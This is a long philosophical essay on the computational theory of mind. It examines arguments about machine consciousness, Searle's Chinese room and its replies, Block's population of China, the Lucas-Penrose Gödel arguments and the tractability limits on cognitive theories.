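*No Substitute for Functionalism* (Ganesh, 2020) argues that many functionalist theories escape the substitution argument. Two networks may have different internal parts and still go through the same abstract states, as two machines can follow one machine table. A theory that depends only on the abstract states assigns both networks the same experience, so swapping them causes no mismatch between predicted experience and reports. This is correct for such networks, but Ganesh claims that it holds for *any* two networks with the same outputs. That requires the theory to ignore every internal difference that doesn't affect outputs, now or later. It would then have to treat a device that tests whether numbers are prime and always answers 0 the same way as one that just answers 0. Such a theory depends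 only on behaviour and comes close to being one that no report could refute.

*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) extends the dilemma to computational theories. Any computable function has a shortest program. If a theory makes different predictions about a brain's program and the shortest equivalent, those predictions can't both match the programs' reports, which are the same. If it makes the same prediction about both, Hoel argues, it depends only on the function and is trivial. He concludes that a good theory must connect consciousness with continual learning, and that language models, which don't keep learning once in use, aren't conscious.

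The first half of that argument assumes that the shortest program's reports are as trustworthy as a person's. A computationalist who thinks it matters how a system produces its answers has a reason to deny this, just as most of us wouldn't conclude from a printed "ouch" that a giant table of prepared answers feels pain. So the argument doesn't refute this kind of computationalism, but it does show that researchers can't confirm it by collecting reports from systems whose consciousness is in doubt.

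### A test of two theories

Researchers can still compare theories of consciousness in people. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of the two theories agreed beforehand on the predictions and the criteria for failure. According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, which many supporters regard as a kind of computation. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's power to affect itself, which depends on its physical causal structure. On this theory, a conventional computer could simulate a whole brain and have almost no consciousness, so strong evidence for the theory would be evidence against the sufficiency claim.

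The team showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods. Workspace theorists expected a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theorists expected areas at the back of the brain to stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was shown.

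Neither theory passed. Activity at the back of the brain did last as long as the picture, but the sustained synchrony was missing. The prefrontal cortex responded when pictures appeared but generally not when they vanished, although the same methods detected such responses elsewhere in the brain. Prefrontal activity carried information about whether people saw a face or an object, but none about which face, and hardly any about which way the face was turned.

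This was a severe test of where and when the theories place consciousness in the brain, but it didn't test whether broadcasting information is enough for consciousness, in a brain or anywhere else. Ferrante and colleagues say that the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly, and that theorists could keep the core and revise the anatomy. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, plan further tests in monkeys and mice. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that the measurements are a bigger problem than the theories.

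### Life instead of computation

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, thinks the sufficiency and identity claims are probably both false of consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Lerchner's argument that computation needs an observer would rule out conscious computation in principle, whereas Seth only judges which view is more likely.

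Seth's own theory, set out in his 2021 book *Being You*, is that the brain continually predicts the causes of its sensory signals, including those from inside the body. It does this above all to keep the body alive, by controlling things like heart rate and blood sugar, and he thinks emotion and the sense of being a self arise from that control. He also argues that a brain has no clean division between software and hardware. If there is no separate program, it makes little sense to suppose that it could run on different hardware.

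A functionalist can accept most of the biology. Bodily regulation is an organised pattern of causes and effects, and a thermostat regulates temperature without being alive. If a machine also had to regulate something like a body to be conscious, consciousness would require more demanding computations than people had thought, but those computations might still be enough. To show that life itself matters, Seth would need cases in which metabolism affects experience other than through the signals that cells exchange.

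Such evidence will be hard to get. Every creature we are confident is conscious is alive, and if the explanatory claim is right, it also computes. To separate the role of life from that of computation, we would need something that performed the computations without being alive, and a way to tell whether it was conscious. Machines may soon meet the first requirement, if they don't already, but using their reports to meet the second runs into the difficulty that Kleiner and Hoel describe.

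Research on machine consciousness often assumes computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that several recent assessments of AI systems state this assumption openly and then check for features that theories of consciousness mention. They try to avoid building it in. They distinguish five levels of description, from outward behaviour to the organism together with its environment, and let the user say how likely each is to be the one that matters. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranges from below 1% to roughly 80%, depending as much on which level the user favours as on how they read the evidence. Chandaria and colleagues stress that these figures don't estimate the true probability, but the range shows how much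 the result depends on the philosophical starting point.

Fitz (2025), in *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, proposes experiments on the idea that consciousness is a functional property that doesn't depend on any particular material. Many small neural networks would be placed in a simulated world, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, where they would predict what happens around them while exchanging messages. Fitz wants to see whether they develop a shared model of themselves. If they did, the experiment would help explain how self-models arise, and if they didn't, that would count against Fitz's account of how they arise. But Fitz assumes computational functionalism from the start, so even the most elaborate self-model would count as conscious only because of that assumption.

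## The Chinese room and the limits of thought experiments

If a machine's reports can't settle whether it has a mind, perhaps reasoning can. In some of the best-known objections to CTM, a philosopher describes an imaginary case, asks what would be true in it, and concludes that the theory is false. Argument alone sometimes refutes a theory, and it can do so in three ways.

- Someone can show that the theory contradicts itself. Galileo did this to the idea that heavier bodies fall faster. Tie a light stone to a heavy one, and the light stone should hold the heavy one back. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster.
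- Someone can show that the theory is empty, because it would fit any finding whatever. This is the purpose of triviality arguments such as Putnam's rock.
- Someone can describe a counterexample. If a person thinks that any four-sided figure with equal sides must have equal angles, a squashed square proves them wrong, and nobody needs to build one. In the same way, a possible system that performs the right computations and has no mind would refute the sufficiency claim.

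Critics who use Gödel's incompleteness theorem against CTM are looking for a contradiction, while the Chinese room and Block's population of China are meant to be counterexamples.

### Searle's argument

Searle's first target was a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's program could do the same because it had a "script", a stored description of what usually happens in restaurants.

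Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand back when he receives others. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, or that they call the shapes he hands back answers. The rules work so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running these rules as a program would do, but he doesn't understand any Chinese.

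The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning like this, using "strong AI" for the sufficiency claim:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle assumed from the start that a program could answer questions in fluent Chinese, so the fact that computers can now do this makes no difference to his argument.

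Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave a more general version:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form by itself doesn't amount to content and isn't enough to produce it.
4. So running a program doesn't amount to having a mind and isn't enough to produce one.

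Searle uses the room to support the third premise. Whatever the program, he argues, a person could follow its rules by hand without learning what the symbols mean. But he also calls the premise a logical truth, which would make the room only an illustration. If the premise isn't a logical truth, the argument depends on what the room shows.

Searle allows that things other than brains might think. He adds a further premise, that brains cause minds, and infers that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to the brain's in this respect. He leaves open whether silicon chips have such powers. He denies only that a machine could have a mind just because it runs a certain program.

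### Does anything else in the room understand?

Searle's critics most often attack the second premise of the first version. In the systems reply, they say that Searle is only one part of the thing that runs the program, like a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules, baskets and scratch paper understands Chinese even though he doesn't.

Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

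Even if Searle memorised the rules and still didn't understand Chinese, it wouldn't follow that nothing in him understood it. Jack Copeland, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't solve them ourselves. David Cole and Ned Block compare the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality, with two people in one head. In the virtual mind reply, Cole and others argue that running a program might create a mind that is neither Searle nor the whole system, much as one games console can run two characters with different abilities. Cole suggests asking the room personal questions. In Searle's own 1990 example, the room answers in Chinese that its favourite colour is blue, but that it also likes green a lot. That isn't Searle's opinion, and he doesn't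 know that anyone has asked about colours.

Searle has two objections to this second mind. The first is that it would be nothing like his English-speaking mind, which knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. The Chinese mind would know only that one squiggle follows another. The only reason to believe in it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is what is in dispute. His second objection is that we would also have to say that stomachs understand, since a stomach has inputs and outputs and we can describe it as running a program.

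The stomach is a poor comparison, because a stomach doesn't give sensible answers to questions. The first objection is better. The systems reply gives no reason to think that anything in the room understands Chinese. But Searle claims to have refuted a theory, so he has to show that nothing there understands Chinese, and he knows from his own case only that he doesn't. A man who had memorised the rules would say he didn't understand Chinese whether or not the rules had created a second mind, so his report isn't evidence either way.

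### Connecting symbols to the world

Supporters of the robot reply agree that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but they think this is because its symbols have no connection to the things they are supposed to stand for. If the computer were inside a robot with cameras and arms, and could see hamburgers and pick them up, one of its symbols might come to mean "hamburger". Supporters of this reply can accept all three of Searle's 1990 premises, as long as they don't say that content comes from the program alone.

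Searle first answers that this concedes his point, because it treats thinking as more than symbol manipulation. Second, he imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he hands out move the robot's arms. He knows none of this, and still understands only his rules.

Fodor replied in 1980 that a man in the head is the wrong kind of link between a symbol and the world, and that one bad link doesn't show that no link would work. He later went further and argued that each symbol in a program has to cause the next step directly, so a setup in which a man reads the symbols and acts on them isn't running the program at all. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms, since it implies that a man who sets out to follow the steps of a program fails to follow them because he set out to.

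Fodor's earlier reply seems stronger, but it conflicts with the identity claim. If a thought is about hamburgers partly because of its links with hamburgers, its nature isn't wholly computational, so the identity claim is false of it. The sufficiency claim also has to change, to say that the right computations *together with* the right connections are enough for a mind. Chalmers had already allowed for something like this when he set aside whatever the environment contributes.

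Other critics think Searle is wrong about programs. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues that a program isn't pure form, because running it makes a machine do things, and that these effects give it a first foothold in meaning. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, also distinguishes a program on the shelf, which can't even add 2 and 2, from a running one. He says that a running program on a fast enough machine can have all the meaning there is, because he doesn't think human thoughts have any deeper kind. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers parodies Searle's reasoning by arguing that following a recipe isn't enough to make a cake, because recipes are formal, form isn't enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly.

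Searle replies that symbols can only trigger the next step in the program, and that people can interpret them however they like. In the room, he could treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while someone looking through the window could treat them as stock market predictions. He asks which semantics the system would then be "giving off".

Reading the Chinese room's symbols as chess moves would be harder than Searle suggests. Every exchange in a long conversation would have to correspond to a legal move, and so would every exchange that would have taken place if the questions had been different. You could invent a code that turned one conversation into one game, much as Putnam grouped the rock's states after the fact, but you would need a new code for the next conversation. The rules therefore limit what the symbols could stand for, although they may not narrow it down to one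 reading. Searle can still say that these limits don't give the symbols a meaning *for* the system, but Dennett thinks there is no such further fact.

### Water pipes and the Chinese gym

Supporters of the brain simulator reply also attack the third premise. They imagine a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and ask what the speaker has that the computer lacks if the whole pattern of activity in a brain isn't enough for understanding.

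Searle finds this odd coming from a supporter of strong AI, since strong AI was supposed to let us understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then changes the example so that the man in the room operates a huge set of water pipes, with a connection for each synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. The rules tell him which taps to turn, and the right answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. To anyone who thinks the two understand it together, he replies that the man could imagine all the pipes in his head.

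As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Searle could report that he himself didn't understand Chinese in the first room, but here he relies on our feeling that plumbing doesn't understand anything. The same is true of his "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who act as the units of a connectionist network. He does give an argument for the gym: a serial machine can do any computation a parallel one can, so if one man doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computation, the crowd doesn't either. But the two machines are equivalent only in their final results, so someone who thinks that understanding depends on the procedure can say that the gym understands and the man doesn't.

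Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, object that a gym is much too small to hold a simulation of the brain. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over 1,000 connections each, so a simulation with one person per connection would need 10¹⁴ people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. No one in the crowd would understand Chinese, just as no single neuron understands English. If somebody did assemble such a crowd and it copied the brain faithfully, the Churchlands think we should assume it could think until we had a reason to believe otherwise.

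The image of the man at his desk is just as misleading. Dennett cites an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man with a pencil doing one operation per second would need about 32 million years to work through one second of brain activity. Searle says speed doesn't matter, because a slow thinker is still a thinker. He may be right, but our confidence that nothing in the room understands comes from picturing a man with baskets and a rule book, and that picture leaves out nearly everything that matters according to the theory.

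### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland don't think that the room understands Chinese. Their complaint is that Searle isn't entitled to his third premise. Researchers in classical AI were betting that symbol manipulation of the right kind *does* produce understanding, so to assume the opposite is to assume that they are wrong. To show how unreliable the premise is, they construct a parallel argument about light:

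1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves don't amount to luminance and aren't enough to produce it.
4. So electricity and magnetism don't amount to light and aren't enough to produce it.

Suppose someone had used this argument in the 1860s, just after Maxwell suggested that light is an electromagnetic wave. To support the third premise, they describe a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the man is making electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark.

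The conclusion is false, and we now know what was wrong with the demonstration. A man who waves a magnet once a second makes waves about 300,000 kilometres long. He would have to wave it about 10¹⁵ times faster to produce visible light. Maxwell could have said this in the 1860s, but his audience would probably have laughed. Churchland and Churchland say he could only have insisted that the dark room proved nothing and asked for more research into whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does.

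Searle answers that the two cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that physicists could investigate, whereas formal symbols have none, and there is nothing left to find out about 0s and 1s. A computer running a program does have physical effects, such as heat and a humming noise, and Searle accepts that it is logically possible for it to give off consciousness too. But that would depend on what the computer is made of, and supporters of strong AI say that the material doesn't matter. So he argues that Churchland and Churchland must be talking either about abstract symbols, which can't cause anything, or about hardware, which is irrelevant.

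Computationalists could appeal to the causal organisation of a machine running the program. This organisation is physical but doesn't depend on one material. There is also much left to discover about it. McCulloch and Pitts's rule for a single neuron fits in a sentence, but decades later people were still finding out what large networks of simple units can do.

The luminous room weakens Searle's argument. The room's darkness is poor evidence against Maxwell's theory because the theory itself implies that people wouldn't see anything. In the same way, anyone who accepts the systems reply expects the man in the Chinese room to notice no understanding. The comparison doesn't support CTM, though, because nobody has a list of properties shared by understanding and computation like the one that persuaded physicists that light is electromagnetic.

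Churchland and Churchland had their own, empirical reasons for doubting classical AI. Programs that followed rules took far longer than a real visual system to recognise objects, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. They thought machines built more like brains were more promising. Later results could have refuted this view, but the success of neural networks has mostly confirmed it.

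### The population of China

*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block 1978) is mainly about experience rather than understanding. Block imagines a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head full of little men. A card on the wall shows the current state, and each man is responsible for one square of a machine table that describes you. One man's only job is to press output button 191 and change the card to M when the card says G and input light 17 comes on.

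In the second version, Block replaces the men with the people of China, who numbered about a billion. Each person has a two-way radio, satellites display the current state, and the whole country runs an artificial body for an hour. Anatoly Mickevich had a similar idea in a 1961 short story, in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

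Block's argument runs as follows:

1. According to machine functionalism, a particular kind of pain *is* a particular state in the table.
2. The Chinese system could be in that state.
3. There is reason to doubt that the system would feel anything.
4. So there is reason to doubt that the pain is that state.

This conclusion is more cautious than Searle's, and it rests on a different kind of evidence. Searle can report that he doesn't understand Chinese, but only the Chinese system itself could report whether it feels pain, and it would say "ouch". Block discounts that report because someone designed the system to behave like a person, which is enough to explain why it says "ouch" and winces.

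One objection is that the system would be too slow to have a mind. Block replies that we might meet intelligent creatures so slow that we could only follow their conversations on time-lapse film. In any case, he says, a version that ran at normal speed is possible, and he only needs it to be possible.

Block's billion people wouldn't be enough. A machine table needs at least one square for every state, and if a person's state depended on only thirty independent yes-or-no matters, there would already be 2³⁰ states, or more than a billion. Block could add more people, since he only needs the case to be possible. But even then only one person would have anything to do at each step, whereas billions of cells in a brain affect one another at the same time. By Chalmers's standard, the population wouldn't have the organisation of a human mind, so he could agree that it feels nothing. A population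 in which each person stood in for a neuron would be a fairer test of Chalmers's view, and it is less obvious whether that population would feel anything.

Block checks whether we simply dislike the idea of a mind made of smaller minds. Suppose that tiny people in tiny spaceships fly about in ways that imitate our elementary particles. You move to their part of the universe, eat the local food, and after a few years your body consists mostly of spaceships. Block thinks that you would still feel pain as you do now. The spaceships leave the workings of your neurons and your psychology as they were, but the little men with their cards replace them with something else. He concludes that our intuition about the little men comes partly from a sensible belief that our mental states depend on having a psychology or a nervous system like ours.

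If that is the source of the intuition, the intuition counts against a theory on which pain is whatever fills the role that common sense gives it. It counts less against a theory that requires the same internal processing as ours, and Block himself says that his doubts apply less to such theories.

### What intuitions can establish

Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" for the Chinese room. In Edge's *Intuition Pumps*, he says he first meant it as an insult, because the room is a story that gets people to say "Aha!" and not an argument with a conclusion. He thinks such stories are fine if people use them well, but he objects that Searle's appeals to what it is like to be the man in the room. That makes it about consciousness, although the argument is supposed to be about meaning.

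Searle rejected this in a reply to Dennett in The New York Review of Books, which followed Searle's November 1995 review of Dennett's work. He wrote that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously. He also denied that the existence of conscious states is a matter of intuition. He argued that we can be wrong about whether the Earth moves, because how things seem can differ from how they are, but if it seems to you that you are conscious, you are.

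Searle's claims about our own conscious states are well supported, but his argument needs more than that. In the Chinese room and the nation of China thought experiments, we have to judge whether something else understands Chinese or feels pain, and we can't tell that from our own case.

The best defence of these examples is that the sufficiency claim already covers them. If anything that performs the right computations has a mind, then so does a system of water pipes or a nation that performs them, and a defender of the claim can't object that the examples are far-fetched. In these cases, the claim goes beyond what we know about people.

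So Searle and Block are entitled to ask the question, but the answer is hard to know. We can prove that a squashed square has unequal angles, but we have no way to check an imaginary nation for pain. We can only notice that the idea strikes us as absurd, and that kind of feeling has been unreliable in the past. Churchland and Churchland mention that George Berkeley couldn't make sense of the idea that sound is nothing but waves in the air, and that some people in the twentieth century couldn't imagine how lifeless matter could make a living thing.

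Block admits all this. He gives the example of "The horse raced past the barn fell", which sounds ungrammatical but is grammatical. It means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell." He also admits that a lump of grey tissue seems no better suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men. We believe that brains can have experiences only because we have both brains and experiences.

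He therefore proposes that we reject a theory with an absurd consequence if we have no independent reason to believe the consequence, can't explain the absurdity away, and have no good reason to believe the theory in the first place. This seems about right, and it means the force of the example depends on how good the theory is. If a computational theory explained as much about pain as Maxwell's theory does about light, we might have to accept a surprising conclusion about China, as people accepted that the Earth moves. Nobody had such a theory in 1978 or has one now.

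We can imagine things that are impossible. People once easily imagined that water was an element, but it couldn't have been, since water is H₂O. If pain is a computational state, a nation in that state that feels nothing is also impossible, however easily we picture it. Chalmers's version of the sufficiency claim is even harder to refute with an imagined counterexample, because it only covers systems that obey our laws of nature.

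### Which claims the arguments would refute

| Argument, if sound | What it would do | What would survive |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Refute the sufficiency claim, and with it the identity claim | The modelling and explanatory claims |
| Population of China | Refute the identity claim for experience, and the sufficiency claim too if the system would feel nothing under our own laws of nature | The modelling and explanatory claims |
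| Triviality arguments | Make the explanatory claim empty, and turn the sufficiency and identity claims into the view that rocks have minds | The modelling claim |
| Argument that people can do mathematics no computer could | Refute the modelling, explanatory and identity claims, at least for mathematical thought | The sufficiency claim |

If the Chinese room refutes the sufficiency claim, it also refutes the identity claim, which entails it. It wouldn't refute the view that a computer with the right program might understand because of some feature of its hardware. Searle says he is attacking only the view that any computer with the right program must understand.

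Searle suggests that programs have nothing to do with how people understand English, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. In 1980 he allowed that a program might be part of the story, calling this "an empirical possibility" that nobody had given any reason to believe. In 1990 he concluded that brains don't produce minds *solely* by running a program. Computation could still help explain how people think. The control unit in a car computes when each cylinder should fire. That computation alone would never move the car, but it explains why the engine runs smoothly. Similarly, something other than computation might give thoughts their content, while computation explains why one thought leads to another, or why people take longer to search a longer list. If Searle is right, computational psychologists need a separate account of why a thought is about hamburgers rather than something else.

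Searle also rejects the explanatory claim, but his reason is a separate argument about observers. In his New York Review of Books reply, he said he had, if anything, conceded too much to computationalism in the Chinese room argument.

Someone can accept Searle's main conclusion and keep the theory, as Fodor did. In 1980 he agreed that running the same program as a person's brain isn't enough by itself for having that person's beliefs. He kept defending CTM because he thought there was considerable evidence that mental processes manipulate symbols, and because Searle hadn't offered another explanation of that evidence.

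## Arguments from mathematics: incompleteness and intractability

Because a proof can be checked in a way that an intuition about a nation of radio operators cannot, some critics of CTM have looked for support in mathematics. The philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose argue that a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 shows that human mathematicians can do something no computer can. Other researchers argue that some of the computations psychologists attribute to the brain would take too long for any brain to finish.

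### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference so precise that a computer could check whether a given text is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its opposite. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some truths about whole numbers unproved. Benacerraf (2003), in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, an essay first published in 1967, sketches the proof. In simplified form, for a system S, it goes like this:

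1. Give every formula of S, and every list of formulas, its own code number. Checking whether a list is a proof of a formula then becomes a calculation with two numbers, much like checking whether one divides the other.
2. S includes arithmetic, so it can express these calculations and carry them out.
3. Construct a formula G that refers to its own code number. On the intended reading, G means that no number is the code of a proof of G in S.
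4. Suppose S proved G. Some number would be the code of that proof, and S could confirm this by calculation. S would then prove the opposite of G as well, so it would be inconsistent.
5. So if S is consistent, it contains no proof of G. That is just what G means, so G is true.

S can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove "if S is consistent, then G". If S could also prove that S is consistent, it could prove G, and by step 4 it would be inconsistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

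### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem against the view that minds are machines:

1. Every computer corresponds to a formal system. Its built-in assumptions are the axioms, its operations are the rules, and the sentences it can produce as true are the theorems.
2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, because people can.
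3. If the machine is consistent, it can't produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
4. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So the machine isn't an adequate model of the mind, and the same goes for any other machine.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but that would make a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates infinitely many Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because the enlarged system also has its own Gödel sentence. Lucas describes the dispute as a game in which his opponent names a machine and Lucas finds the sentence it can't produce.

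The weak point is step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that much about itself. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski 2020) credits Putnam with publishing this kind of criticism in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared. Krajewski's example is NF, a set theory that the philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. When Krajewski wrote, nobody knew whether NF was consistent, so even people who understood Gödel's proof couldn't tell whether NF's Gödel sentence was true. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw proved NF consistent in 2024, in a long proof checked by computer.

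### What Lucas assumes about people

Lucas's argument requires people to be consistent, but mathematicians make mistakes that last for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody found the error until 1890. Lucas answers that such mistakes are malfunctions, not policies. People withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence.

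This is a reasonable description of mathematicians, but it doesn't help the argument much. Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* quotes a 1948 report in which Turing restricts the result to machines that must never give a wrong answer. The restricted result doesn't cover a machine that makes mistakes and corrects them. Putnam (1995), reviewing Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, adds that a program simulating real mathematicians would have to be able to retract what it had accepted as proved, and that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to such programs. Their list of accepted sentences can shrink as well as grow, while the theorems of a formal system are fixed. Lucas thinks that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's results, but that is true only if some formal system generates exactly the sentences the machine never withdraws, and there need not be one.

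Lucas's argument also requires people to know that they are consistent. He says we must assume this for thought to be possible at all. But an assumption can be necessary and still be false, and if minds were machines, Gödel's second theorem would prevent them from proving their own consistency. Lucas accepts this, but replies that the theorem doesn't limit a mind that isn't a machine in this way. His argument therefore relies on an ability that people have only if his conclusion is true.

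Turing (1950) had already pointed out that logicians had shown each machine has limits, while people had merely stated, without any sort of proof, that the human intellect has none. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated how a person could have such a limit with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* discusses. If Lucas is consistent, the sentence is true and everybody except Lucas can consistently assert it, but few people would conclude that he has a different kind of mind from everyone else.

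### A machine that can't tell which machine it is

Benacerraf tried to turn Lucas's reasoning into a rigorous argument. Suppose that you prove only truths, and that some machine M, whose program you can read, meets three conditions:

- You can prove that M includes basic arithmetic.
- You can prove that you can prove everything M can.
- M can prove everything you can.

Since you prove only truths, the statements you can prove are consistent with one another, and you have just proved this. By the second condition, you can conclude that M is consistent. By the first, you can translate this conclusion into an arithmetical statement of M's consistency. By the third, M can prove that statement too. It follows from Gödel's second theorem that M is inconsistent, so M proves falsehoods, and by the second condition you can prove them as well. This contradicts the assumption that you prove only truths.

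So no machine meets all three conditions. Lucas rejects the third, but rejecting either of the others also removes the contradiction. You might be a machine with a program so complicated that you could never prove it gives only correct answers. Benacerraf remarks that such a machine couldn't obey Socrates's instruction to know itself. Lucas accepts in his 1968 reply, *Satan stultified* (Lucas 2003), that the argument needs philosophical premises as well as mathematical ones.

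Gödel had reached a similar view. In a 1972 remark that Krajewski quotes, he said that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, although they couldn't *prove* that it was equivalent. Neuroscientists could therefore have excellent evidence for a computational theory of mathematical thought without contradicting Gödel's theorems.

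Lucas's game doesn't avoid the problem. Krajewski proves that anyone who plays it by a fixed method will contradict himself. Suppose the method answers every consistent machine with a sentence that the machine can't produce. Then a machine can be built that applies the method to every possible program, one after another, and prints all the answers. If its output were consistent, the method would have to answer it with a sentence that it doesn't print. But it prints every answer the method gives, so the answers must contradict one another. The contradiction arises because the method also answers inconsistent machines, which no general procedure can separate from the consistent ones. If Lucas replies that he doesn't follow a fixed method, he is assuming that he can do something no machine can.

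### Penrose's two versions

Penrose's argument is more careful. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he argues that no program we could *know* to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, can capture all of human mathematical ability. Putnam accepts this, as does Chalmers in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995). Penrose must then rule out that a sound program captures this ability without our being able to know that it is sound. He says that such a program would consist of axioms and rules, and that we would surely recognise the rules we reason by as valid.

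Putnam imagines the program as a volume of code the size of the New York telephone book. We might recognise every rule that mathematicians consciously use and still be unable to tell that this program generates exactly those rules. Chalmers adds that a simulation of a brain wouldn't look like a list of axioms and rules. You could convert it into one, but the "rules" might be as complicated as the original network.

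Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect the program. In Chalmers's simplified version, I suppose that I know I am the system F. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F is sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must then be sound too, so I know that its Gödel sentence is true. But with this extra knowledge I am F′, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence.

Chalmers finds this much more challenging, but he traces the contradiction to the claim that I know I am sound. For any reasoner that can do arithmetic and is certain of its own consistency, computer or not, Gödel's technique gives a sentence that is true exactly if the reasoner doesn't believe it. The reasoner can work out that believing the sentence would make it inconsistent. Being certain of its consistency, it concludes that it doesn't believe the sentence, and therefore that the sentence is true.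 Now it believes the sentence, and has contradicted itself. Minds that don't compute would reach the same contradiction, so it is no reason to think that we don't compute.

This objection doesn't rule out ordinary, fallible confidence in our own consistency. But such confidence gives us only fallible confidence in the Gödel sentence, and nothing in Gödel's theorems prevents a machine from having the same.

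### What the AI proofs of 2026 change

The AI proofs of 2026, some of which computers checked line by line, show that machines can do original mathematics in practice. They don't refute Lucas's 1961 argument, because a consistent system still has a Gödel sentence however many theorems it proves. Lucas himself allowed that machines might outdo people in nearly every respect.

The proofs don't help Lucas either. A proof-checking program works within a formal system, so there are truths it can never certify by that system's rules. A mathematician who wants to prove more has to adopt a stronger system and trust it, and an AI system can propose the same step. Neural networks that search for proofs also make mistakes, which the checker catches. So the network is not the infallible machine that Lucas's argument requires, and with the checker it resembles his own picture of a person who makes mistakes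 and corrects them.

### Computations that would take too long

Gödel's theorems concern what a machine could do with unlimited time. When time is limited, mathematics does rule out some computational theories. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defends the *tractable cognition thesis*, that people's mental capacities are limited to functions that can be computed with a brain's resources. On this view, a theory in which people compute anything harder must be wrong as it stands.

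Suppose a theory claims that before people accept a new belief, they check whether all their beliefs could be true together. Each statement could be true or false, so n statements have 2ⁿ combinations. The table assumes that a brain checks 10,000 combinations a second, and compares checking every combination with a procedure that needs only n² steps.

| Statements | Combinations | Time to check them all | Time for n² steps |
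|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | about a million | 1.7 minutes | 0.04 seconds |
| 30 | about a billion | 30 hours | 0.09 seconds |
| 40 | about a trillion | 3.5 years | 0.16 seconds |
| 60 | about a billion billion | 3.7 million years | 0.36 seconds |

A faster brain wouldn't help much. At 10¹⁵ combinations a second, checking 100 statements would still take about 40 million years. Some methods avoid trying every combination and work well in many cases. But the problem is NP-hard, so on the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, no method is fast in every case.

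Researchers have reported that many serious theories are intractable. Van Rooij (2018) lists examples from vision, planning, grammar learning and decision-making, along with the theory that people update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

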